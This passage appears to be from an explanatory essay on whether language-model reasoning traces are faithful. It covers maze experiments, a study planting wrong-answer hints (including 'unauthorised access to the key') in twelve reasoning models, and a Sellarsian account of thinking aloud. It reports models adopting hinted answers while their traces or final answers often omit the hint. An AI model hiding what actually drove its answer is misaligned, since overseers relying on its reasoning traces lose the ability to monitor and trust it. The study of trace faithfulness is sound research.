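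The swapped traces didn't describe a search of the maze, so they must have helped in some other way. They may have allowed more computation, as the dots did, or given the network a consistent pattern to fit. A model's better performance with a trace is therefore poor evidence that it reasons in the trace's sentences. But this result doesn't show that large models ignore the content of their traces, because these networks had only about 380 million parameters and learned only mazes. The answers of gpt-oss-20b, a much larger model, did depend on the numbers in its early sentences.

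### Planted hints

Even if the sentences in a trace affect the answer, the trace may leave out something else that influenced it. To test for this, Young gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. The models switched to that answer 10,276 times, and each time he checked whether the trace acknowledged the hint.

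Young's main judge was another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the hint or merely mentioned it. By this standard, the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of cases, from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A second method accepted any trace with suitable keywords and sent the rest to a panel of three models. The two methods gave these rates for the five hints that consisted of added text:

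| What the hint claimed | Claude's verdict | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's data tags give this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

In the professor's row, nearly all the traces passed the looser test, but Claude classified only about half as relying on the professor's opinion. A trace might mention that a professor favours C but give an argument about chemistry as the reason for choosing it. The size of this gap also shows how much the rates depend on the judge, and the study is a single-author preprint with no human labels to check either method.

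Young also found, using keywords alone, that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 per cent of traces and about 28.6 per cent of final answers. He suggests that models recognise the influence but suppress it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that a short answer leaves out most of the working, whatever it contains.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to look for arguments for C, and those arguments might then lead to the answer. The trace would be incomplete, but it would still show reasoning that produced the answer. To test whether this happened, researchers would have to alter the arguments as well as the hint. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) similarly advises treating a trace as weak evidence of the underlying computation when such changes barely affect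 the answer.

### Causing an answer and explaining it

People also misreport why they think what they think. A juror might trust a witness because of his accent, even though all her inner speech is about his alibi. Sellars can accept this, since he denied that people have infallible access to their own thoughts. Buckner reports that the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan goes further and doubts that inner speech could be as central to self-knowledge as others think.

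This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that Young's results disqualify traces as thinking. The juror did judge that the alibi was sound, even if the accent influenced her. But the comparison helps less with the maze networks. The juror's thought about the alibi presumably affects what she says to the other jurors and which evidence she asks to see again, whereas a swapped trace has no such connection with the maze. Researchers could also measure how often people leave out an influence by giving them Young's questions and hints and asking them to talk aloud as they work.

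On Sellars's account, written reasoning is thinking out loud only if its sentences help cause what follows in a way that fits their meaning. The sentences don't also have to describe their own causes. When Mara says "It's raining", her remark is a thought about rain even if she could not explain what led her to it. Reporting one's reasons is a further skill, like the one Jones taught Dick. An accurate explanation written after the answer was fixed would show that skill, but it would not be the reasoning that produced the answer.

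Most of the experiments test something slightly different from what Sellars needs. Scalena and colleagues counted whether an answer changed after they altered the numbers, but not whether it changed to the one the new numbers implied. In the multiplication example, a researcher could change "340" to "350" and let the model continue. If it answered 418, the sentence would be serving as a premise in the inference. An answer of 731 would suggest only that the change had disrupted the calculation. If the model wrote 408 without comment, it was probably not relying on the sentence. If it wrote "Wait, 17 × 20 is 340" and then gave 408, the correction would have affected the answer, as Sellars's idea of self-criticism requires.
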